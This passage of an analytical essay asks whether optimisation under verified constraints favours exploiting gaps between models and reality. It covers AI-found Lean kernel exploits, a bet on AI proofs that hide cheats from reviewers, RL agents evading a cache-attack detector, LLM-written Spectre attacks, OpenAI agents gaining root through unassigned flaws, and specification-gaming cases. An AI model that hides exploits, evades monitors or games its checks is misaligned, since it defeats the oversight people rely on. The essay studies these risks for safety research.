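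Independent kernels can also help find bugs before an attacker does. According to a Lean presentation in June 2026, disagreements between kernels expose faults that neither would reveal alone. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, publishes each checker's results on a collection of small files. Some of these files test nested types and field extraction, the features behind the summer's exploits. A test suite can catch known bugs that return and bugs closely related to them, but it offers less protection against new kinds.

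A more ambitious response is to prove the checker correct. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, does this for a version of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. The proof extends down to the machine code, so it covers the compiler and runtime as well as the kernel. Anyone who relies on Candle still has to trust the processor, the model of its instruction set and HOL4, the proof assistant used for the proof. It was Kumar who published the Collatz file, so the demonstration also promoted this approach.

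Lean has no equivalent yet, though Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* project aims to verify a Lean checker in Lean. Carneiro reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. To make the kernel faster, the Lean 4 developers added direct support for large numbers, nested types and field extraction, which introduced some soundness bugs. The 2026 faults fit this account well. The Collatz file exploited one kernel through nested types and the other through field extraction, one of OpenAI's exploits also used field extraction, and the GMP bugs concerned large numbers.

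So there is a case for doing less in the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took it up in response to the Collatz affair, while acknowledging that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Breitner's lean-inductive-models partly does this by translating Lean's data types into simpler forms that are easier to check. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality bug. Lean's developers have also made the official kernel check the recursion rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking, and limited the size of the numbers it calculates.

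Lean's developers have been quick to fix reported faults. After Trail of Bits reported a bug, they fixed the memory-safety part in about three hours, and the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code in five days. A quick fix is less help to someone who accepted a proof before the fix and doesn't check it again. Brossard also noted that Lean had no security policy or private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so researchers had to report them in public.

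### A bet on how long a false proof could last

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists made a public $256 bet on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof would pass comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining the proof. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a theorem that subtly misstates the claim. The specialist betting against this outcome writes and reviews Lean metaprograms.

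Both sides of the bet expect people and AIs to find more soundness bugs, and both expect some model to cheat. They disagree about whether a cheat could be good enough to fool the people examining it. The Collatz file would not have settled the bet, because anyone who examined it could see the cheat.

The bettor who expects this to happen argues that AI companies have strong reason to train models on Lean, since it checks each proof automatically. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and a model trained to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring would probably also be good at fooling people. The bettor therefore expects models to learn to hide exploits as they learn to find them.

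The sceptic thinks exploits of this kind are brittle. The ill-formed definition in the Collatz file passed the kernel, but it produces an error when written out as ordinary Lean source, and trying to inspect it in Lean's editor fails. Investigators can automatically run tests like these on every definition in a suspicious proof. They can also work from the exported data, which cannot compromise their tools. An exploit would have to pass every such test, including ones its author didn't foresee.

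The other bettor points out that code can be very hard for people to interpret, and imagines an innocent-looking tactic that corrupts memory and so breaks soundness. The sceptic thinks people can audit a short file well enough, and worries more about an exploit buried in a very large one. AI-written proofs are already too long for anyone to read in full. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 has about 17 million lines. The Hindustan Times reports that the organisation behind Lean declared full confidence in it a day later, after running it through the checker. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also passed checkers that members of the community had built themselves, de Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026). A model that didn't know about those private checkers would have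 found it very hard to prepare an exploit for them.

The most worrying outcome is a false proof that nobody detects, and the bet would count it as a win for the sceptic, because the first bettor wins only if somebody finds the flaw. The sceptic also concedes having said little about misstated theorems, which no kernel can detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 398 provable defects, such as false or vacuous statements, in widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. People had written most of these without intending to deceive.

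## Automated search for hardware leaks

An automated search for hardware leaks has to run its candidates and measure what happens, because a leaking processor still computes the right results. The only evidence of the leak is a timing difference or some other physical signal, usually mixed with noise. A soundness bug in Lean is easier to recognize, because the kernel accepts a proof of `False`.

A program repeatedly generates a short sequence of instructions or memory accesses, runs it with different values of a secret, and compares a measurement, such as the time a read took, between the runs. If the measurement depends on the secret, the program keeps the sequence and tries variations on it. The search can find a leak without any theory of why it exists, just as artificial evolution in Adrian Thompson's 1990s experiments produced circuits that depended on physical effects no circuit diagram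 showed.

A result's significance depends on what the searcher knew at the start and what counted as success. *Reproducing* an attack means writing a working version of a published one. *Adapting* an attack means making it work on a chip with different caches, timers or instructions. *Discovering* means finding a leak that nobody had described. Only discovery would threaten a system whose designers had already dealt with every known leak.

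### A guessing game

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turned cache attacks into a game for reinforcement learning. In each round, the victim program has a secret address. The agent can read one of its own addresses and see whether the read was fast or slow, make the victim read the secret address, or end the round by guessing the secret. In some versions it can also flush a line from the cache.

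A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and every action before the guess costs 0.01. An agent that takes $n$ actions and then guesses correctly with probability $q$ therefore scores on average

$$2q - 1 - 0.01n$$

With four possible addresses, guessing immediately scores −0.5. When each address belongs to a different one-line cache set, textbook prime-and-probe fills all four sets, runs the victim and checks all four again, which scores 0.91. The agent found a sequence that fills and checks only three sets and scores 0.93. If none of the three has changed, the victim must have used the fourth.

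Luo and colleagues told the agent which addresses it and the victim could use, but not how the cache was organised or how it chose which line to evict. They also let the agent decide when the victim ran, which a real attacker often can't do. The agent found working attacks on all 17 simulated caches in the main set of tests. It also succeeded in seven tests on three Intel processors, with attack sequences that were at least 99.3% accurate. This took several hours, whereas working out a processor's eviction rule by other methods can take up to 100 hours.

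The hardware tests were easier than a real attack. Both programs ran in one process on one core, and the agent only had to tell whether the victim had read a particular address. A measurement tool gave the agent clean access to a single cache set.

Random search would have been much slower. For a cache set with $N$ lines, prime-and-probe reads $N$ addresses in any order, runs the victim, and reads the $N$ addresses again. There are $N+1$ possible actions at each of these $2N+1$ steps, followed by a guess between two answers. On average, one random sequence in

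$$M = \frac{2(N+1)^{2N+1}}{(N!)^2}$$

is a successful prime-and-probe attack. With eight lines, that is one in about 20 million sequences, or 369 million steps, while the agent needed about a million. The comparison probably flatters the agent, because shorter attacks exist and a random search might find one of those first. But $M$ grows exponentially with the number of lines, and large shared caches usually have more than eight per set.

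### A cache that a formal model had cleared

The AutoCAT result most relevant to verified systems concerns the partition-locked cache, a research design that lets a program lock its own cache lines so that no other program can evict them. An earlier formal analysis had concluded that this design was secure if the attacker and victim shared no addresses. After about an hour of training, AutoCAT's agent found an attack in that setting.

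The formal model tracked which addresses were in the cache but left out the cache's record of recently used lines, which determines what the cache evicts next. When the victim reads its locked line, the cached addresses stay the same, but the record changes. The agent then reads a new address twice. Whether the cache keeps the new line after the first read depends on the record, so the speed of the second read reveals whether the victim read its locked line.

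This is a small cross-layer leak, and the agent found it without knowing what the formal model had omitted. Other researchers had recently published the same attack, so it was not new. The cache was also simulated, and Luo and colleagues had programmed the record of recent use into the simulator. An agent trained there can find only the leaks the simulator contains.

They also tested the agent against safeguards. One was a machine-learning classifier trained to recognise prime-and-probe from the way two programs take turns using the same cache lines. When the agent lost points for being caught, it learned attacks that the classifier almost never noticed:

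| Attack | Guesses per action | Correct guesses | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prime-and-probe | 0.163 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Agent with no penalty for detection | 0.228 | 99.8% | 71.5% |
| Agent with a penalty for detection | 0.168 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The classifier had learned only from textbook attacks, so a better-trained one would have done better. AutoCAT's successor *MACTA* trains attackers and detectors together.

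Another safeguard raised an alarm whenever the victim's own data was missing from the cache. The agent avoided the alarm by overlapping the steps of two published attacks. Luo and colleagues worked out the general principle by hand, extended it to larger caches and named the resulting attack StealthyStreamline. On four Intel processors, it carried 22 to 71% more data per second than an earlier attack of the same kind.

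### Penalising useless actions

Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025), in *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, tried to make AutoCAT faster. Each training run finds only one attack sequence, and a run took over two hours on their machine. They found that between 16 and 43% of the agent's actions left the cache unchanged, such as flushing a line that wasn't in it. They gave the agent a small extra penalty for each such action.

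Across simulated caches, training time fell by only 4.84% on average. It fell by 28% in the best case but rose by 57% in the worst. Nakanishi and Akiyama suspect that in the worst case the agent needed some of the "useless" flushes to be sure that every line was empty. The definition of "useless" also has a more general problem, because in prime-and-probe a fast read can leave the cache unchanged and still show that the victim did not use that set.

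The method also works only in simulation so far, because it compares the contents of the cache before and after each action. On a real processor, inspecting the cache could change its contents.

### Language models that write attacks

AutoCAT's agent chose from a short list of actions, whereas *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) had language models write complete attack programs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, and the programs carried out two known attacks, prime-and-probe and the version of Spectre in which the processor runs ahead of a bounds check.

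Without help, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre program in two of ten runs, and the other models never did. No model produced a working prime-and-probe attack. The failed programs often contained the right parts in the wrong order. In one GPT-4o program, the processor finished the bounds check before the speculative read could happen, so nothing leaked.

uGen supplies the missing knowledge. Dipta and colleagues started from working attack code and labelled its essential parts. Agents compared the models' failed programs with this code and, for each part a model could not reconstruct, wrote a short guide explaining why the part matters, how to write it and where to put it. A human expert revised five of GPT-4o's eight Spectre guides and one of Qwen's six, but none of Claude's five. One agent then wrote each attack from scratch with the guides, while another ran it and reported what went wrong.

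The table shows how often this worked in ten runs.

| Processor | Attack | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Tiger Lake | Spectre | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| AMD Ryzen 9 | Spectre | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Arm Neoverse-N1 | Spectre | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Intel Tiger Lake | Prime-and-probe | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| AMD Ryzen 9 | Prime-and-probe | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Arm Neoverse-N1 | Prime-and-probe | 70% | 70% | 70% |

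On the AMD processor, a run cost between \$1.15 and \$3.01 on average and took about four to seven minutes.

A Spectre program passed if it recovered at least half the bytes of a test secret. A prime-and-probe program passed if the victim's activity changed its timing by at least five cycles. Five cycles is far less than the usual gap between a cached read and one from main memory, and passing this test does not show that a program can steal a key.

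Much of the success came from the guides. In ten runs of the Spectre task on the Arm processor, a single Qwen agent with every measuring tool but no guides never succeeded, and it often attributed its failures to the machine's defences or noise. With the guides, it succeeded five times. Two agents with the guides and the tools succeeded seven times, but only once without the specialised measuring tools. The tools mattered because processors differ. The threshold between a fast and a slow read was 250 to 270 units of the timer on the AMD processor and 2 units of the timer on the Arm processor.

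uGen reproduces known attacks and adapts them to new chips, but Dipta and colleagues say they found no new vulnerabilities. The models they used were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026 (GPT-4o came out two years earlier), so newer ones would probably need less help.

### Measuring an undocumented processor

Adapting an attack is easier if the attacker knows how the chip's predictors and caches behave, but manufacturers often don't publish this. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that discovers this behavior by experiment. The language model GLM-5.3-Flash fills five roles in the system, including designing an experiment, writing the test program and interpreting the measurements.

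People supply a question about the processor, the form the answer should take, and a way to run programs on the processor. Lyu and colleagues chose 26 questions based on what Spectre attacks need. These include how many return addresses the processor remembers and whether training in one program affects predictions in another.

| Processor | Questions scored | Correct attempts | Answered correctly at least once in five attempts |
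|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910 | 16 | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Simulated processor (gem5) | 20 | 83.0% | 100% |

On a third processor, the SiFive P550, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, but Lyu and colleagues had no reference answers to score them against.

The agents did not receive the reference answers or the simulator's source code and settings. However, the C910's design is public, so the language model could have learned some of the answers in training. The simulator is a better test because the researchers could change its hidden settings. The agents correctly measured the number of return addresses the simulator stored, both at 8 and after the researchers doubled it to 16.

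The agents failed in all five attempts to determine how many instructions the C910 can run speculatively before it detects a wrong guess, which matters a great deal for Spectre. An average attempt used 12.9 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A single agent doing all the jobs with the same checks used 2.9 million but was right less than a quarter of the time on the C910.

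One of those checks guards against false positives by making the agents state, before running an experiment, what each possible explanation predicts. In one test, the simulated processor's prefetcher was off. Reading data in order took 6.9 cycles per cache line, compared with 15.8 in shuffled order, and without the check the agents wrongly concluded that the prefetcher was on. With the check, they also had to test whether a line they had never read was already in the cache. It was there in at most 3 of 200 trials, so they correctly reported no prefetching. A search for leaks needs a similar check, because one that tries thousands of sequences will find many timing differences unrelated to a secret.

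### Variants and new classes

ProcReverser measures properties of processors and does not look for attacks. The best evidence that automated tools can discover leaks comes from Revizor, an older tool that found previously unreported variants of speculative leaks by comparing processors with a contract. StealthyStreamline was also a new attack, but it combined existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI's agents communicated across isolated virtual machines through shared hardware when the company asked them to.

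None of these searches found a new class of leak comparable to Rowhammer or Hertzbleed, partly because each could detect a leak only through signals that people had chosen. Widening the search makes it harder. Luo and colleagues note that Osiris, which looks for timing channels by trying combinations of instructions, uses only three instructions at a time. Agents that design their own experiments, such as ProcReverser's, could in principle also choose new signals, but so far they have answered questions that people set.

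Search could also shorten the time between noticing a leak and exploiting it. According to Luo and colleagues, a design-analysis tool called SecVerilog identified a leak through the marks that caches put on modified data, but nobody published an attack sequence that used it until seven years later. An attacker who knew about such a leak could now have an agent search for the attack sequence.

### Linux as a baseline

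AI agents have been much more productive at finding ordinary software bugs. In October 2026 OpenAI used them to search the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that they wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model behind the agents as GPT-6 Cyber.

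Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) describes an audit of the Linux kernel by AI agents. The agents first picked out about 7% of the kernel's code to examine, and within 12 hours they had listed 2,308 possible bugs. For each one, an agent wrote a program to trigger the bug, ran it in a virtual machine with a memory-error detector, and revised the program until the bug appeared or the agent reached its limit. This confirmed 1,724 of the bugs. Only 3.1% of the rest came from faulty analysis. Others needed, for example, special privileges or conditions that were hard to recreate in time.

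The whole run cost \$1,213,430, or \$1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. In July, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits for \$513,690, or about \$3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The cost per exploit thus fell by more than half in three months, even though the kernel's code had become harder to attack, as Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes. In a separate test on a hardened kernel that exposed less code, the agents produced 21 exploits for \$32,936. A sample of 166 exploits from the main run contained ten techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and the outside experts they consulted.

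These results don't measure how well agents would do against a verified system. Linux as a whole has no proof of correctness, and the agents were looking for mistakes in source code they could read. Against seL4, an attacker would have to look for a false assumption in the proof. The attacker would also have far less code to search, because seL4's kernel is a few hundred times smaller than the 2.8 million lines of Linux the agents examined. A memory-error detector gives a fairly clear signal when something goes wrong, whereas a timing leak may show up only as a slight difference across thousands of noisy measurements.

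Even with a clear signal, the agents did not always exploit the bug OpenAI had assigned. In an early run they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had gained full control through a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned bug.

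## Does searching under verified constraints favour leaks?

OpenAI's early check on its Linux agents apparently tested only whether an agent had taken full control of the machine, so a flaw that nobody had assigned counted as much as the right one. An AI that may carry out only verified plans could come to use a cross-layer leak in a similar way, without anyone asking it to. The argument that it will has five premises:

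1. The verified model omits some effects of the real system.
2. Some plans that pass verification use those effects.
3. Those plans score higher than the others.
4. The search can recognise the higher score.
5. The search is strong enough to reach such a plan.

If all five hold, the search will tend to pick a leaking plan. It needs only a score and enough candidates, not bad intent or a concept of a leak.

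### How well the premises hold

Almost every model of a physical machine omits something, and seL4's developers say this about their own. But an omission matters only if it can break the proved property. For example, models of memory leave out the gravitational pull between neighbouring cells, which no program will ever exploit.

Whether a permitted plan can use an omitted effect depends on which actions the AI is allowed to take. The self-training attack on Linux needed only comparisons and forward jumps. A heating controller that picks one of three settings every hour probably has no plan that could flip a bit or measure cache timing.

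Leaking plans, where they exist, may be common or extremely rare. Random edits to IronFleet's server exposed a gap in its specification after tens to thousands of attempts, whereas a random sequence of cache operations is almost never a prime-and-probe attack.

The claim that leaking plans score higher is the easiest to doubt. A random bit flip usually crashes a program or spoils its output, and a delivery planner gains nothing from knowing which cache lines another program used. A leak raises the score only if the score depends on something the constraint blocks. A trading program would earn more if it could infer a rival's orders from timing, and a scheduler judged on the speed of its own jobs would score higher by slowing everyone else's. The constraint can itself create the gain. If a safety margin holds a robot to half its possible speed, a plan that gets around the margin could score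 much higher. There is no such gain when the constraint doesn't lower the best possible score.

A search that scores plans only in the verified model cannot detect the higher score, because that requires measurements from the real system or knowledge about it.

The strength of a search depends on whether it can build on partial success, as well as on the number of candidates. If exploiting part of a leak improves the score a little, a search that builds on such gains, as AutoCAT's did, will find the full exploit much sooner than random guessing. Rowhammer offers much less guidance, because a program that stops just short of the flip threshold doesn't improve the score at all.

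### A toy calculation

Suppose that one verified plan in 100,000 uses a leak. The scores of ordinary plans follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the leak adds 6 points in the real world. The search picks $n$ verified plans at random and carries out the best of them. The chance that at least one of the $n$ plans leaks is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-5}\right)^n$$

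which is about 1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for 100,000 and practically 100% for 10 million. If there is a leaking plan, it usually wins. The best of 100,000 ordinary plans typically scores about 4.4, whereas leaking plans average 6. Since a leaking plan occasionally loses, the best of 100,000 leaks about 61% of the time.

Now suppose the search scores plans only in the model. Leaking plans don't get the extra 6 points there, so a leaking plan is no more likely to score highest than any other. The chance that the highest-scoring plan leaks is then one in 100,000, however many plans the search compares.

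This protection assumes that leaks are unrelated to the model's score, but many leaks occur at extreme settings. Rowhammer requires unusually frequent memory accesses, resonance requires unusually regular pushes, and rounding errors change a network's answer only near a decision boundary. If plans with such settings also score well in the model, a stronger search will reach them more often. In a mild version, leaking plans score an average of 2 points higher in the model than other plans. In a severe version, all plans that score above 4.26 in the model leak, and only those plans, which is still one plan in 100,000. The table gives the chance that the chosen plan leaks.

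| Plans compared | Real-world scores | Model scores, leaks unrelated to score | Model scores, mild link | Model scores, severe link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 0.001% | 6% | Almost 100% |

With the severe link, confining the search to the model gives no protection. The size of the gain matters as well as the rarity of the leak. If the leak added only 2 points in the real world instead of 6, the real-world figures would fall to those for the mild link.

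Real systems could resemble any of these columns. The best plan under a constraint often lies right at the constraint's limit, where small errors in the model matter most, and that is where Jia and Rinard found their counterexamples to verified networks. But optimizing can also make a search less likely to find a leak. Fast programs tend to keep their data in the cache, so they activate memory rows less often than slow ones, and a search for speed would then be less likely to trigger Rowhammer.

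### A planner confined to the model

A planner that works entirely inside a model can favour a plan because the model leaves out a drawback, but not because it leaves out a benefit. Suppose the quickest way to move a robot arm shakes it at its natural frequency. If the model treats the arm as rigid, it leaves out the shaking, so the planner rates the plan as better than it is.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of this from 2018. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens in the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained a controller entirely inside the network's predictions. The controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the predicted monsters from shooting, and made fireballs fade as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy like this looks good in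 the learned game but will fail in the real one. Their controller could also read the network's internal state, which made the flaw easier to find. The experiment didn't involve verification, but a proof that the player survives in the learned game could have been valid.

There is also a theorem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and writes $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$. A model is exploitable if for some pair of policies

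$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi) < J_{\text{real}}(\pi')$$

so that the model prefers the policy that is really worse. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the model and reality rank the policies differently at all, provided that neither rates every policy the same and that the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions slightly in every direction. This holds even among policies that are all nearly optimal. A verified constraint wouldn't prevent it if the constraint leaves that much freedom.

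The theorem doesn't say that a search will find the pair, or that the difference is large enough to matter. A second result limits the difference. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, let $H$ be roughly the number of steps ahead that the planner takes into account, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, over all situations and actions. Rearranged, the result is that the model and reality can't both be wrong about each other's ranking by more than

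$$\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{1+\delta(H-1)}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001, this is 0.09 points out of a possible 10 when $H$ is 10, and 9 out of a possible 100 when $H$ is 100. So when the planner looks ten times as far ahead, the same error affects about ten times as large a share of the total.

This is little reassurance about leaks, because $\delta$ is the largest error, not the average. If a cell's next access is almost certain to flip it but the model gives that flip zero probability, $\delta$ is close to 1 no matter how accurate the model is elsewhere. The limit is then about $H - 1$, nearly the whole range of possible rewards.

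How much planners exploit their models in practice is less clear. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a planner that follows the slope of the predicted score exploits errors more than one that samples plans at random. All the planners overestimated their reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 points for the shortest plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for the longest. Part of this was due to a method of estimating rewards that is biased upward by design. The plain slope-following planner overestimated the most on longer plans, but a version that combined it with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. So a more sophisticated search doesn't always exploit the model more, at least at this scale.

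*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows the effect of comparing more candidates. When a checker that ran each candidate selected the best of $N$, the true score kept rising with $N$ and reached 0.83. When a learned checker selected the best candidate, the score it assigned also kept rising, but the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. The learned checker proved nothing, so this is evidence about flawed scores, not sound verifiers. But a planner that uses a flawed model to score its verified plans would face the same problem.

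Some constraints also permit violations by design. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a theorem about average or probable behaviour does not guarantee that every run will obey the rule. If a verifier accepts any plan with a predicted accident risk of up to 1%, and riskier plans are faster, a strong search for speed will choose a plan at the 1% limit. Any error in the model then puts the real risk above the limit about as often as below it, and probably more often, because the search favours fast plans, and some of those pass only because the model underestimates their risk.

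### A learner with feedback from the real system

Training on real results would have exposed the Doom controller's trick immediately. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* goes further and argues that reality is the only reward an optimizer cannot game. This holds for plans that succeed only in the model, but with a cross-layer leak, feedback from reality is what lets the search detect the gain.

An experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), which Dharna and colleagues also describe, shows how this can happen. Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to configure a real circuit board as an oscillator with a steady 25 kHz signal. They left out capacitors, which usually set an oscillator's frequency, to see what the search would do without them. One circuit got a nearly perfect score but was a radio receiver, not a stable oscillator. Tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified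 the signals they picked up from nearby computers.

The score was partly at fault, because it rewarded any output, even noise, and checked the output's steadiness for only 2 milliseconds at a time. But the circuit could exploit this only because the board was physical. In a simulation without radio waves, the same design would have scored low, and evolution would have dropped it.

Something similar can happen between layers of software. Researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II, using a program that passed the agents' commands to the game. The agents' scores rose, but they had learned to run out of the area where the program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them, so the researchers had to change the boundary.

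The radio, the StarCraft agents and AutoCAT's tests on Intel processors suggest that a learner can find and use an effect without a description of it. None of these learners had to prove its plans safe first. The DeepSeek prover did have to pass a checker, but its trick relied on a hidden warning, not on hardware. Dharna and colleagues conclude that optimisation can potentially exploit every degree of freedom in its surroundings. They chose their 26 cases for being surprising, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

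Learning from a real system also takes time. Ten million trials take under three hours if each lasts a millisecond, but 116 days at a second each and 19 years at a minute each. Noise adds to the time. If the variation between trials is ten times the gain, detecting the gain takes several hundred repeats of a plan. Programs on a fast processor are therefore much more exposed than plans for a chemical plant. A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI and pools their results would shorten these times in proportion.

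### A reasoner that has read about lower layers

A language model trained on public text can learn about Rowhammer without seeing a bit flip. It can therefore consider a leak that no trial has produced, without a score to guide it there. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the hacker's way of thinking as an extreme reductionism, which looks past a system's abstractions and treats it as parts for building something else. For an AI that can do this, it hardly matters that leaking plans are rare among random ones. If its knowledge raises the share of leaking plans among its proposals from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the best of only 1,000 plans in the toy calculation will almost always leak.

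A model may know that an attack exists without being able to carry it out. The language models in the uGen experiments rarely succeeded without written guides. Newer models found soundness bugs in Lean and communicated across virtual machines, but they did so because people had asked them to. So there is good evidence that a reasoner can use lower layers on request, but much less evidence about whether one would do so on its own while trying to get a high score.

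Knowledge of how people normally do things may even reduce exploitation. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned Minecraft from videos of human players and then improved by trial and reward. A quirk of the game let players make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it, and this earned the reward even though the item was useless. An agent trained on a broad range of videos learned to exploit the quirk, but one trained only on the first minutes of play, where people repeatedly craft basic tools, did not. The researchers suspect that the second agent had a stronger habit of crafting properly. This is only one case, and it concerns imitating players more than reasoning about machines.

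A reasoner that relies on published work is also limited to known effects and new combinations of them. Finding another phenomenon like Rowhammer would take experiments. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to let AIs act only through a verifier. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach but restricts it to AIs that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. But Rowhammer needed no new physics, so this restriction would not exclude an AI that found a similar leak.

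### Omohundro and Dickson

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has claimed that powerful AI adversaries will look for and try to exploit weaknesses in the models that engineers design with. A weak model is often good enough against ordinary people, but he argues that a model used against such an AI must account for every process the AI could use. He describes engineering as a stack of models, each justified by the one below it. The model of a digital circuit, for example, rests on a model of its physical layout, which rests on a model of how the materials behave. His main example of an attack through a lower layer is Rowhammer. In another, an adversary who can interfere with the manufacture of a steel beam can make the engineer's equations for how it bends wrong.

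Omohundro made these points in reply to Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. For example, engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure to software.

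Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one a proof describes. Checking would mean taking it apart to look for manufacturing defects and hidden changes, and then continuing to inspect it. The problem arises even without sabotage. For instance, the DRAM chips that Olgun and colleagues measured had flip thresholds that changed over time.

Omohundro answers that the laws of physics are already known well enough. Current theory accurately predicts every experiment at energies below about $10^{11}$ electron volts, away from black holes and similar extremes. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts. He expects a very capable AI to look for flaws in physics as well, but thinks people can calculate how much time and energy it would need to reach conditions where the theory fails.

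This doesn't really address the problem with Rowhammer, which violated the approximation that cells in neighbouring rows don't affect one another, rather than a physical law. Engineers use many such approximations, each suited to a particular purpose, to derive a usable model of a chip from the laws of physics, and they often fill the gaps with measurements. An adversary needs to find only one approximation that fails under conditions nobody tested.

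Some of the criticism of Dickson is fair too. One commenter called the essay a straw man because it attacks the idea of proving any DNA sequence harmless by simulating whole human bodies. The proposals it criticises included much narrower aims, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Ammann adds that a safety model doesn't have to be exact as long as its bounds contain whatever happens, just as a good bound on rounding error contains the actual error.

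Ammann was also answering Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving safety relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Showing that the model matches the world gets harder as the AI's actions reach further. For example, proving that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in another computer on the internet would require a model of that computer that includes the fault.

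Omohundro and Dickson agree that a proof applies only to the model it is about. They disagree about whether engineers can build models that leave an adversary nothing to exploit. Whoever is right, Dickson's argument supports only the premise that models omit things, not the conclusion that a search will exploit the omissions. Omohundro assumes that exploitation, because the claim is about adversaries, who by definition want the safeguard to fail.

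### How favourable the conditions must be

Sceptics about hardware attacks accept that Rowhammer works in a laboratory but think it depends on too many conditions elsewhere. The attacker has to run code on the target, know its exact hardware and software, and know which bit to flip and where it is. The code must also run uninterrupted for long enough, without the machine crashing or repairing its memory first. A small device that runs only code from read-only memory meets almost none of these conditions. Eight years after the first paper, sceptics could still say they knew of no attack outside research.

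*ρHammer* (2025) provides evidence for this. It says that working out how a machine assigns addresses to physical rows is a critical prerequisite for Rowhammer attacks, and that earlier methods become impractical on recent Intel processors, where the assignments are more complicated. But the paper's purpose was to present a new method for overcoming that obstacle.

Other conditions that attacks require are common. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that two attacks through graphics memory work only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default setting. A later attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. GPUThor overcame another obstacle, error correction on graphics processors.

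An AI confined to verified programs meets the hardest condition from the start, because the system is built to run its code. The AI may also have months to work and many chances to measure the machine. A planner that only sends a few numbers to a separate, simple controller has far fewer opportunities. The sceptical argument is therefore strong for small, fixed-purpose devices but much weaker for a general computer that runs whatever passes the verifier.

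Sceptics also point to redundancy, but it mainly protects against independent faults. Suppose three computers run the same program and use the majority result. If each independently suffers a particular bit flip with a small probability $q$, the chance that at least two suffer it is about $3q^2$, or three in a million when $q$ is one in 1,000. Voting gives little protection against leaks that all three computers share. Three identical processors would round a sum the same way and could leak the same secret through their timing.

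### Stumbling into a leak and seeking one

Evolution found the radio design by accident. Nothing in the search represented radio waves, and the design was kept because of its score. An AI seeks a leak if it represents the leak as a means to one of its goals and looks for a way to use it.

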